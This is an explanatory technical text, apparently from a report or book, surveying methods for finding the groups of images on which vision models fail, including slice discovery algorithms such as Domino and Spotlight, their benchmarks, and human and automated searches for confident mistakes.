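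NIST says that ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires both the Gini coefficient and the comparison with the geometric mean. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) says that the standard prescribes no single measure and calls for results group by group. The two accounts are compatible if the standard requires both numbers without ranking them. The group rates are more useful than either number, because anyone who has them, along with the threshold and the number of people in each group, can calculate any summary measure and can see that system C is a bad purchase.

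## Searching test results for failing groups that nobody has labelled

To compare error rates between groups of people, a tester has to think of the groups beforehand and label each person. The company with the invented pedestrian detector had done neither for its worst failure, which was in rain at night. It had 374 errors in 10,000 images and no record of which images were taken in those conditions. Slice discovery software searches results like these for groups of similar images on which the model does badly, and it can find patterns nobody has thought of. But the best program missed almost two-thirds of the 1,235 failures planted in one test, and a person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

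### Stating the problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. The inputs are a trained model and a set of images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. The output is a set of slicing functions, each of which takes an image and its label and returns 1 if the image belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The model underperforms on a group if

average performance inside the group < average performance outside it − ε

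where ε is a margin that the team chooses. The invented detector is right on 60% of images of night rain and 97% of the rest, so that group qualifies for any margin below 37 points.

The group must also be coherent, meaning its members share a property that a person in the field would recognise. No formula fully captures this, so the software uses closeness in an embedding as a stand-in.

Four images are enough to show how the algorithms differ. Each image contains one pedestrian, and its embedding has two numbers, one for darkness and one for rain.

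| Image | Position | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | (0, 0) | Found |
| Wet day | (0, 2) | Missed |
| Dry night | (3, 0) | Found |
| Wet night | (3, 2) | Missed |

The detector fails in rain, but a program that sorted the images into two groups by position alone would not reveal this. It would separate day from night, because they lie 3 apart while dry and wet lie only 2 apart. Each group would then contain one miss in two images, the same as the average.

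### GEORGE: clustering within each class

GEORGE, the algorithm that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *No Subclass Left Behind*, deals with this by using the model's own embedding, in which images that the model treats differently tend to lie apart. It works in four steps:

1. Record the numbers in the model's last layer before the answer, for every image.
2. Compress them to a few dimensions with UMAP, a standard program that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
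3. Take one class at a time, such as all the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung", and divide it into clusters.
4. Count the errors in each cluster.

GEORGE uses the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. This score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering often missed small groups even when they were well separated, so GEORGE also splits the clusters further and discards splits that look spurious.

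There is good reason to expect this to work, because the model's answer depends only on that last layer. If two kinds of X-ray had the same spread of values there, the model would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means those values differ, and a larger gap makes the two kinds easier to separate. Each kind of failure may not form its own cluster, though, because several unrelated kinds can end up in the same region.

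On average across four image classification tasks, the accuracy of the worst cluster was less than half as far from the accuracy of the worst true subgroup as overall accuracy was. When Sohoni and colleagues retrained the models to do better on their worst cluster, the error rate on the worst true subgroup fell by 22%, compared with 51% when they used the true subgroup labels.

### Spotlight: moving a weighted region

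GEORGE never puts two classes in the same cluster, so it can't find a failure that spans several of them. D'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for one bad region at a time instead, whatever the labels. They give each image a weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ × (distance from xᵢ to μ)², 0)

where xᵢ is here the image's embedding, μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ sets how narrow it is. An image at the centre has weight 1, and an image far away has weight 0. The algorithm then adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss. Loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is, and it is largest for confident mistakes.

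In the four-image example, let a miss have loss 1 and a success loss 0, and set τ to 0.2. A spotlight centred among all four images, at (1.5, 1), gives each a weight of 0.35 and has an average loss of 0.5. Moving the centre to (1.5, 2) gives the two wet images a weight of 0.55 each and the two dry images a weight of 0, so the average loss rises to 1.

With no limit on its size, the spotlight would shrink onto the single image with the highest loss, so d'Eon and colleagues require a minimum total weight. For vision models, they set it at 2% of the number of images because smaller spotlights showed no clear theme and larger ones were too broad. To find another region, the program reduces the loss of the images it has already found and searches again.

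The researchers tried this on a model that predicts gender from faces. Five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The researchers confirmed the demographic patterns using the dataset's age and race labels, which the program had not been given. They judged the other patterns by eye. The images with the highest losses were more mixed, and so were GEORGE's three worst clusters. The researchers describe their results on chest X-rays as more ambiguous.

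### Domino: adding errors to the clustering

Domino divides all the images into groups at once, and it uses the labels and the model's answers as well as the positions. It fits a mixture model, which treats each image as coming from one of several groups, by maximising

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is group j's share of the images. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a bell-shaped curve that is highest when image i's embedding zᵢ lies at the group's centre. The last two terms are the fraction of the group that has the same true label yᵢ as image i, and the fraction for which the model gives the same answer ŷᵢ. The error weight γ sets how much these two terms count relative to the embedding's position.

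The four images show what γ does. Suppose each image belongs wholly to one of two equal groups, and each group's curve has a spread of 1. All four images contain a pedestrian, so the true-label term is always 1 and drops out. Maximising ℓ then means minimising half the sum of each image's squared distance to its group centre, plus γ times the sum of −log P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ).

If the groups are day and night, every image is a distance of 1 from its centre, so the distance penalty is 4 × 1 / 2 = 2. Each group is half found and half missed, so the answer penalty is γ × 4 × log 2 = 2.77γ. If the groups are dry and wet, every image is 1.5 from its centre, so the distance penalty is 4 × 2.25 / 2 = 4.5, but the answers within each group agree, so the answer penalty is 0.

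| Groups | Cost at γ = 0 | Cost at γ = 1 | Cost at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night | 2.0 | 4.8 | 29.7 |
| Dry and wet | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Once γ exceeds about 0.9, the cheaper grouping is dry and wet, and the program finds the failure.

A high weight can make the program group unrelated failures. Suppose the detector had missed the pedestrians on the wet day and the dry night, which have neither weather nor light in common. Grouping these two misses would have a cost of 6.5. At γ = 1, grouping by day and night would have a lower cost, 4.8, so the program would report no failing group. At γ = 10, it would pair the two misses and report a group with a 100% error rate and no shared property.

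*Domino* uses γ = 10. That is less extreme than it looks here, because real distances add up over as many as 128 numbers instead of two. *Domino* recommends lowering γ if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them.

The program fits 25 groups and keeps those in which the model's answers differ most from the labels. It starts from groups of images that share both a label and an answer, because starting from position alone produced groups that mixed different kinds of error.

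Domino can also describe its groups, because its embedding puts text and images in the same space. It averages the embeddings of the images in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, a group of missed pedestrians would probably get the description "pedestrian". The phrases come from a list that someone prepares beforehand, so Domino can't name a property that is missing from the list. For celebrity portraits, the list had 10,000 phrases, made by filling in thirty templates such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". For X-rays, it came from about 160,000 doctors' reports.

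### PlaneSpot: clustering on a flat map

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced a simpler method, PlaneSpot, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They reasoned that clustering is easier in few dimensions, so they reduced the model's own embedding to two. They then added the model's confidence in the correct class as a third dimension, multiplied by a weight that has much the same role as γ, and fitted an ordinary mixture model to the result.

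PlaneSpot ranks its groups by error rate times number of errors. For the invented detector, night rain would score 0.4 × 80 = 32, and a group of ten odd images that the detector got all wrong would score 1 × 10 = 10. An engineer can also look at the flat map and may notice a small, oddly shaped patch of errors that a clustering program would miss.

### Domino's 1,235 planted slices

To score these programs, researchers need failures whose membership they already know. Eyuboglu's team made 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and a known failing slice. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They created the failures in three ways:

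| Kind of slice | How they created it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | One subclass made up only 1–10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlated | The label had a correlation of 0.2–0.8 with another property, which could become a shortcut | 706 |
| Mislabelled | 1–30% of the labels in one subclass were wrong | 327 |

The Domino paper trained a model for each setting and kept the setting only if accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice than on the rest of the data. Domino found 36% of the slices, and earlier methods found no more than 23%.

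Domino's advantage depends on the kind of slice. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, its mixture model scored about twice as high as GEORGE, the next best method. On correlated slices, which make up more than half the settings, it lost to a method that just groups images by their true label and the model's prediction. This puts all the misses in one group. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of its misses will be patients without drains, so that group already largely matches the slice. A team should look through these groups before trying a more complex method.

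The choice of embedding also mattered. With trained models, CLIP's embedding scored nearly 15 points higher than the model's own, but no higher than one from BiT, a large network trained without text. So although CLIP's training on captions lets Domino name the groups, it's unclear whether that training also helps Domino find them.

These results are precision-at-10 scores. The tester takes the ten images that belong most strongly to a discovered group and counts how many come from the planted slice. If eight do, the score is 0.8. Domino returns several groups, and the tester uses the score of the one that best matches the slice.

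A program can score 1.0 by finding only ten images from a slice of 200. Returning four meaningless groups alongside a good one doesn't lower its score, although an engineer would have to examine all five. It also gets no credit for finding a real failure that nobody planted. To check for this problem, the researchers simulated models whose other errors were random, and programs often scored higher on these.

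Precision-at-10 also doesn't measure whether anyone could tell what the ten images share. Domino's descriptions are scored separately, by how highly it ranks the slice's name or a synonym among thousands of phrases. In the photograph settings, it ranked one of these first 35–41% of the time and in the top ten 49–57% of the time. Neither score measures whether people draw the right conclusion from a group (see the section on checking that a failure is real).

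### Why published rankings disagree

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, reran three methods on Domino's benchmark and added their own, MCSD. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, then picks a set of images with both high losses and many links among themselves. These are the precision-at-10 scores, in per cent:

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
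|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

PlaneSpot came last on all three kinds, but it came first in the test by Plumb and colleagues. They drew simple pictures of squares, circles and other shapes, and trained models to fail on one, two or three types of picture. Because they had created every picture, they knew all of each model's failures and could also count false discoveries. They counted a failure as found only if the returned groups covered at least 80% of it, and they counted a group towards a failure only if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that failure. They then repeated the test on real photographs with both thresholds at 50%.

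| Method | Failures found, drawn shapes | False groups, drawn shapes | Failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

They could not calculate false groups for the photographs, since the models had probably also learned failures that nobody planted.

Every method did worse when a model had more failures, partly because the methods merged several failures into one group. Most also did worse on narrow failures, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras. These weaknesses matter in practice because a real system is likely to have several failures, and a team is least likely to have thought of the narrow ones. Domino's benchmark plants only one failure per model.

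The two tests differ in how they create failures and in what they count, so they don't show which method is better in general. Each method also did best in the paper that introduced it. A team could get more relevant evidence by planting a failure in its own data, for example by pasting a small mark onto some of the training images, and checking whether each method finds it.

### CB-SLICE: groups based on the model's own concepts

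A separate network chooses the words Domino uses to describe a group, so the description may have little to do with how the model reached its answers. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size or the background, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone.

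CB-SLICE changes one concept estimate at a time on the images that the model got wrong, to find the concepts that most affect the answer. It clusters those images by their estimates for these concepts. It then describes each cluster with the concepts that most strongly determine which images belong to it.

The researchers tested it on four datasets, each with two known failing groups. One dataset, MNIST-Sum, asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. The table gives precision-at-10 for models that learned the concepts first and the answers afterwards:

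| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land or water birds) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (men or women) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift (cats or dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Eight failing groups is a small sample, and the scores depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues report that Domino scored 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA. The two teams' Waterbirds results probably differ partly because Konforti's team resampled the validation images so that land birds mostly appeared on land, as in training, which left fewer failures to find. This makes the test harder but more realistic. On CelebA, the two teams gave their models different tasks.

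CB-SLICE's explanations are its most useful feature. In one Waterbirds group, the model mistook land birds for water birds. CB-SLICE showed that the model had also wrongly judged these birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so an engineer who blamed the watery background would have collected the wrong pictures.

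CB-SLICE needs a list of concepts and labels for them, and it can't explain a failure using a concept that isn't on the list. The Waterbirds model used 112 labels for parts of birds. A team whose system has no concept layer would have to add one or train a second model, and the second model may not make the same mistakes as the first.

### GH-ESD: failures on individual objects

All these methods treat each image as either right or wrong. If a detector misses one of twenty pedestrians in a street scene, the nineteen it finds can hide whatever was unusual about the one it missed. GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues first released as SliceLens, examines each object separately.

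GH-ESD starts with hypotheses in plain language. Some come from a language model, which lists likely difficulties for the task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Others come from automatic captions of image regions. A multimodal model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently with the score.

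To test GH-ESD, the researchers built a benchmark from over 12,000 images. Three specialists defined 21 failing slices for object detection and 21 for segmentation (outlining objects exactly), and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. On detection, GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which tags objects and searches combinations of tags, and 0.28 for a method adapted from whole images. On precision-at-5, GH-ESD scored 0.78, barely ahead of the 0.77 for HiBug2 running on the same language model.

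The benchmark was easier than real test results would be, because the researchers removed every error that didn't belong to one of their slices. A more serious problem is that most of the performance comes from difficulties a language model can list before it is given any images. Hypotheses from the model's general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those from the images scored 0.21. GH-ESD is therefore similar to writing a checklist of hazards and testing each one, which is valuable but is weaker evidence that software can find failures no one would have guessed.

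The slices help with repairs. Training with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people raised a detector's bicycle score from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary extra training raised it only to 28.6.

### Chest X-rays with reports and records

Hospitals have more than images to search. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, added radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each X-ray to Domino's embedding. They planted a shortcut based on tubes and other devices, a shortage of side views, and wrong labels on front views. Each experiment used 300 test images, a fifth of them from the failing group, and they repeated it 100 times. The table shows average precision-at-10 for some of the combinations they tried:

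| Information used | Shortcut | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and technical data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Technical data only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping, all errors together | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the technical data record whether an X-ray is a side view, so a hospital could have counted errors by view instead. With wrong labels, grouping by image was no better than taking all the errors together.

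The program describes a group with words that are more common in that group's reports than in the reports of correctly classified patients. For the shortcut, it returned words such as "tube" and "line". For the wrongly labelled front views, it returned "portable", which is a clue only to someone who knows that portable machines take front views.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for failures that nobody had planted. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, and ran a version of Domino that forms groups without the true labels. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups Domino returned, but only from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex and other illnesses.

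The range is wider partly because the software uses the model's predictions to form its groups, so it tends to collect images with high scores whatever they show. In the worst group, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, correctly identifying 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. The researchers found nothing else these images had in common. The group is still a reason to have a doctor check such cases, but an engineer can't tell from it what to fix.

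Other groups were more informative. In one that was mostly heavy men, the model found about 10% of enlarged hearts, against 47% overall. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy for pacemaker patients from 70.0% to 73.2%, although with only 200 labelled images the gain could be chance.

Several groups had no explanation in the records. Two of them had similar profiles, with many tubes and other devices, yet the model found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Such groups may mean little to a doctor, a criticism *Beyond Metadata* makes of slice discovery in general.

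### Conditions for finding anything

Slice discovery can find a failure only if the test images contain enough examples of it. If the invented company had never photographed rain at night, no algorithm could have found the problem. A few examples may not be enough either. In a set of 10,000 images, Spotlight's 2% minimum is a total weight of 200, so a slice of 20 images would make up at most a tenth of any spotlight. The invented slice is 2% of the test images, a much smaller share than the failing group had in Liu and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels. Even there, every version of their program improved when they raised the group's share from 20% to 30%.

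The results also depend on the embedding. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their search with an embedding trained on medical images and text instead of CLIP's. The accuracy gaps were about as large, but the groups were different. Four of the 15 were linked to lung disease, compared with none before, and the link to body weight disappeared. Running the search with more than one embedding is an easy precaution against missing groups.

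Because embeddings can lose traces of scanner noise, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* instead groups X-rays by their balance of fine detail and broad shading. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. X-rays with an unusual balance often gave worse results, but in some collections they gave better ones, so an unusual balance is a reason to check the model but doesn't prove that it fails.

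Users also have to choose settings such as the number of groups and the error weight. Plumb and colleagues found that two settings with almost the same average score performed considerably differently on broad and narrow failures. A team that doesn't know its model's failures can't directly tune the settings for them.

Finally, the labels have to be right. If a label is wrong, a confident, correct answer counts as a very large error. When D'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a model that judges whether product reviews are positive, almost all the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled, such as a complaint about a wasted purchase rated four or five stars. Spotlight's groups mostly left these reviews out because the reviews were scattered. But if mislabelled examples share a property, as with the worn joints labelled "normal" in MURA, the software can return them as a failing group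 even where the model was right.

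## Having people search for confident mistakes

Slice discovery needs labelled images. The hypothetical pedestrian-detection company could easily collect more images, because its test cars record all day, but a person has to look at each one to judge whether the detector was right. The detector's confident mistakes score as high as its correct answers, so the company has to decide which high-scoring answers are worth paying someone to check.

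Checking answers at random is inefficient when mistakes are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. An inspector would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had missed, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. Checking the least certain answers finds more errors per label, but mostly ones that the classifier nearly got right.

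### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. They needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for someone to check their pages, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The second version showed the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are much easier to find than harmful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

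The researchers then made a separate task for each kind of error and tied the payment to the classifier's confidence. Players earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for an error. They got the full 50 cents if the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer was close to 100%, and proportionally less if it was lower.

For comparison, students inspected pages sampled evenly across the classifier's range of scores. The researchers ran the test on two classifiers:

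| Classifier | Errors among players' submissions | Errors among students' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | 25% | 16% |

In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless. The percentages somewhat overstate the players' success, because players saw the classifier's answer before submitting and could discard pages it got right. A more persuasive result is that a new model trained on the players' errors learned to classify them accurately, so the errors followed patterns. That model did poorly on the students' errors, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of mistake.

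This approach is harder to use with images because finding or making a picture that fools a model takes much more work than writing a sentence that does, as Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) point out in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*. They ask people only to describe existing images. For each image the model labels confidently, their program ranks the other images by similarity to it twice, once using the model's features and once using the nouns in people's descriptions. If the two rankings differ greatly, the label is probably wrong. In their example, a model never trained on aeroplanes labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a score of 0.999. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law instead give people simple rules that approximate the model's behaviour and ask for examples that break them.

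### Spending 500 labels

A team can also have software choose the images and ask people only to label them. Suppose the invented company has 50,000 unlabelled street images in which the detector gave no box a score above 0.3. Nobody would normally review these, but 490 of them, about 1%, show a pedestrian.

Software sorts the images by similarity into 20 partitions of 2,500. One partition, mostly images of wet nights, contains 300 of the missed pedestrians, a rate of 12%. The other 19 contain 10 each, a rate of 0.4%. The company can afford to label 500 images.

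| Plan | Labels | Missed pedestrians found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 from all the images | 5 |
| Guided, first pass | 10 from each partition, 200 in all | 2 |
| Guided, second pass | 300 from the wet-night partition | 36 |

The guided plan finds about 38 missed pedestrians instead of 5, but this depends on the first pass identifying the right partition. The first ten wet-night labels have a 28% chance of revealing no mistakes, and there is a roughly even chance that at least one ordinary partition reveals a mistake. If the 490 mistakes were spread evenly across the partitions, both plans would find about 5.

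The guided labels also can't be used directly to estimate how often the detector fails, because they would give a rate of nearly 8% when the true rate is 1%.

### Choosing the next label with a bandit algorithm

Committing 300 labels after one quick pass is risky, so Lakkaraju and colleagues choose each label in the light of all the earlier ones. Their method is a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each partition is a machine, and the reward for a label is

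u = (1 if it reveals a confident mistake, otherwise 0) − γ × cost

In their image experiment, the cost was 1 and γ was 0.2, so a label earned 0.8 if it revealed a mistake and −0.2 if it didn't. The algorithm labels one image from each partition, then always picks the partition with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 log N / n)

where N is the total number of labels so far and n is the number spent on that partition. The second term is large for partitions with few labels, which gives them another chance.

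For example, suppose 80 labels in partition A revealed 24 mistakes and 20 labels in partition B revealed 2. The average rewards are 0.1 and −0.1. Adding the second term gives 0.44 for A and 0.58 for B, so the next label goes to B, although its error rate is much lower. If B's error rate is still 10% after 40 labels, its value will have fallen to 0.39, below A's 0.45, and the search will have returned to A.

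The full method also gives less weight to old results as a partition runs out of images. A label collected when 80 images remained counts half as much once only 40 remain.

Lakkaraju's team tested this on real photographs, using a model trained, as in their toy example, on images in which every dog was black and no cat was. They searched the images that the model had labelled "cat" with a score above 0.65, and obtained labels for a fifth of them. The algorithm used many of these labels on partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and fewer on white cats, which the model had learned correctly. It earned more reward than choosing images at random, by lowest certainty, or by least similarity to the training images.

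The method assumes that mistakes cluster and that the features used for partitioning can separate them. Han and colleagues object that it will miss mistakes scattered thinly across many partitions. The criticism is fair, but scattered mistakes are also less likely to share a fixable cause.

### Rewarding coverage

In the 500-label example, nearly all of the 38 mistakes would be the same failure. The reward encourages this because the bandit gets as much for the fortieth missed pedestrian on a wet night as for the first one in fog. Bansal and Weld showed this effect in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (2018), using a model that had never been trained on black cats. Most of the first five mistakes that an ideal bandit strategy returned were similar tabby cats near a cage.

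They propose scoring the whole set of discovered mistakes, S, by how well it covers the images being searched:

U = Σₓ cₓ × (similarity of x to the closest mistake in S)

where cₓ is the model's confidence in its answer on image x. Suppose 100 images of wet nights all have a confidence of 0.9. The first mistake found among them has a similarity of 0.9 to the rest, so it earns about 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81. A second one that raises the similarity to 0.95 adds only 4.5. A first mistake in a separate group of 30 foggy images, with the same confidence and similarity, adds about 24. The search therefore moves on to the fog.

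At each step, the program picks the image with the highest expected gain, which is its estimated chance of being a mistake times the coverage it would add. On four datasets, the program scored 24–46% higher than the bandit and reached 48–74% of the score of a similar search that was given the locations of all the mistakes. The bandit's lower score is unsurprising, since it was designed for a different measure.

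A reply, *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), reports that checking the least certain images gets a higher coverage score on the same four test sets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. The reply treats this result as a sign that the measure is flawed. The formula does have an obvious gap, because it counts the model's confidence on the images that a mistake covers but not on the mistake itself. A mistake barely above the confidence threshold can therefore score as high as one made with near certainty. Coverage is still a sensible goal, but a team that uses this formula should also check how confident the model was in each mistake returned.

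### AdaVision: describing, retrieving and refining

These searches are limited to images the team has already collected. AdaVision, a tool that Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, searches a collection of five billion captioned web images instead:

1. A person types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves images whose CLIP embeddings lie close to it.
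2. The model under test runs on these images, and the person marks some of its answers as right, wrong or off-topic.
3. The tool searches again, using a blend of the description's embedding and those of up to three images, preferably failures.
4. A small classifier, retrained after every round, moves likely failures to the top of the results.
5. The person narrows the description as a pattern emerges, or picks a new one from a language model's suggestions.

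Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field each tried the full tool and a plain search version, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve found at least two distinct failure modes with it, compared with one using plain search. For example, Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

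Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino. They took 30 descriptions of failing groups from each method, collected new images that matched, and counted how often two image classifiers, the stronger of which is ViT-H/14, failed on them.

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with two ways of writing captions | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
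| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The Domino figures exclude descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the object. These made up a third of the descriptions from one captioning method and over 60% from the other. But Domino could search only a standard set of test photographs, on which a strong model makes few mistakes. AdaVision's advantage may come as much from having five billion images to search as from the person using it.

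The failures were useful for improving the model. Further training on 600 images from the AdaVision groups raised ViT-H/14's accuracy on new images from those groups from 73% to 91%, without changing its overall accuracy.

The web has many photos of snowy stop signs but few X-rays from a particular scanner, and CLIP represents medical and satellite images less well. It also handles descriptions of several relationships between objects poorly. A hospital could use the same procedure on its own archive but would probably need a different embedding.

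### Who should search

Crowd workers cost little, and *Beat the Machine* showed that they can find serious errors without special training. But they need carefully designed incentives, and someone else has to check the errors they report.

Checking whether a classifier has made a mistake can be hard, because people may disagree about the correct label. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* announced CATS4ML, a public challenge to find photographs that image classifiers confidently mislabel. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) analysed the results. Ten people submitted 10,668 distinct image-label pairs, using 23 labels such as "bird", "canoe" and "nurse". When other people judged whether each label fitted, they failed to reach a two-thirds majority on 38.5% of the pairs. Of the 6,564 pairs they agreed on, at least one of six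 Google models mislabelled 73%, and all six mislabelled 10.8%.

Judgments also differed by country. Two-thirds of the American judges said that one artistic depiction showed a bird, most of the Canadians said it didn't, and all the Indian judges were unsure. Parrish and colleagues recommend recruiting labellers from the communities that a system will affect. Their results support using these labellers to decide what counts as a mistake, but the researchers didn't test whether they also find more mistakes.

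Domain experts can recognise patterns that other people would miss, such as the missing chest drains the radiologist noticed. Their time is expensive, so it makes sense to have software or crowd workers narrow down the images first. Developers know the model and its training images, but the interviews about the room-recognition model suggest that many won't look for hidden failures unless prompted.

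Developers may also have to guess what matters to users. Eight of Gao's participants looked for captions that would badly mislead a visually impaired person in a kitchen or a school. The researchers had recruited them for their technical training, and blind people who rely on such captions might have searched for different things. No study in this section compared developers, crowd workers, experts and affected people on the same search, so the best mix is still a matter of judgement.

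### The objection that people look where they expect trouble

A person who types "stop sign in snow" already suspects that snow is a problem. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* that human searchers favour prominent objects and overlook subtle details. People may also search where it is convenient. CATS4ML participants could choose among the 23 labels, and 26% of their entries were for "bird". Parrish's team attributes this partly to how easy it is to browse for birds.

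One reply is that the person's first idea is only a starting point. In AdaVision, each new search builds on the failures already found, and a language model suggests descriptions the person may not have considered. The bandit algorithm doesn't require a hunch because it gets a label from every partition, but it still depends on the features someone chose for partitioning.

These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A team can protect itself by reserving part of its labeling budget, perhaps a fifth, for images chosen at random. A random sample will rarely include a rare failure, but nobody's expectations influence which images are in it.

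### Multimodal models as searchers

Another response is to have a model do the searching. Jain's team trained one multimodal model to ask questions that another would get wrong. A third model judged the answers. The reward for a question was

R = D × V × (1 − C) − P

V is 1 if the question is clear and answerable from the image, and C is 1 if the answer is correct. D is higher for questions unlike earlier ones, and P is a penalty for invalid questions.

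On 1,000 everyday photographs, a small model got 32% of valid questions wrong when the questioner was untrained and 48% when it was trained. Without D, the model got 67% wrong, but the questions became repetitive and covered 108 kinds of skill instead of 126. Bansal and Weld found the same trade-off between finding more failures and finding a wider variety of them.

Some of the trained questions are contrived, such as asking which traffic light is left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Failures on these may matter little in ordinary use. The model that scored the final results matched human judges' verdicts on only 75% of answers, so some of the reported failures are disputable. A larger model under test got only 29% of the questions wrong overall, but it got about half of those about signs and logos wrong.

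*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces an agent that guesses which features a vision model relies on, tests the guess on generated and edited images, and revises it if the results don't fit. The agent reported that YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A safety team would want to follow this up, because pedestrians also cross where there is no crosswalk.

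Replacing the person with an agent changes the search's blind spots but does not remove them. The agent did worse on test models with unusual planted preferences, such as an apron detector that favoured aprons worn by men, and Li and colleagues think confirmation bias is the likely reason. It also tended to stop too early. When either of two features was enough to raise a model's score, the agent found both in only one of five test models.

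### Multimodal models as labellers

Models can also supply labels, which would let a budget of 500 cover many more examples. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o classified the errors in 1,182 statements about 50 images. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

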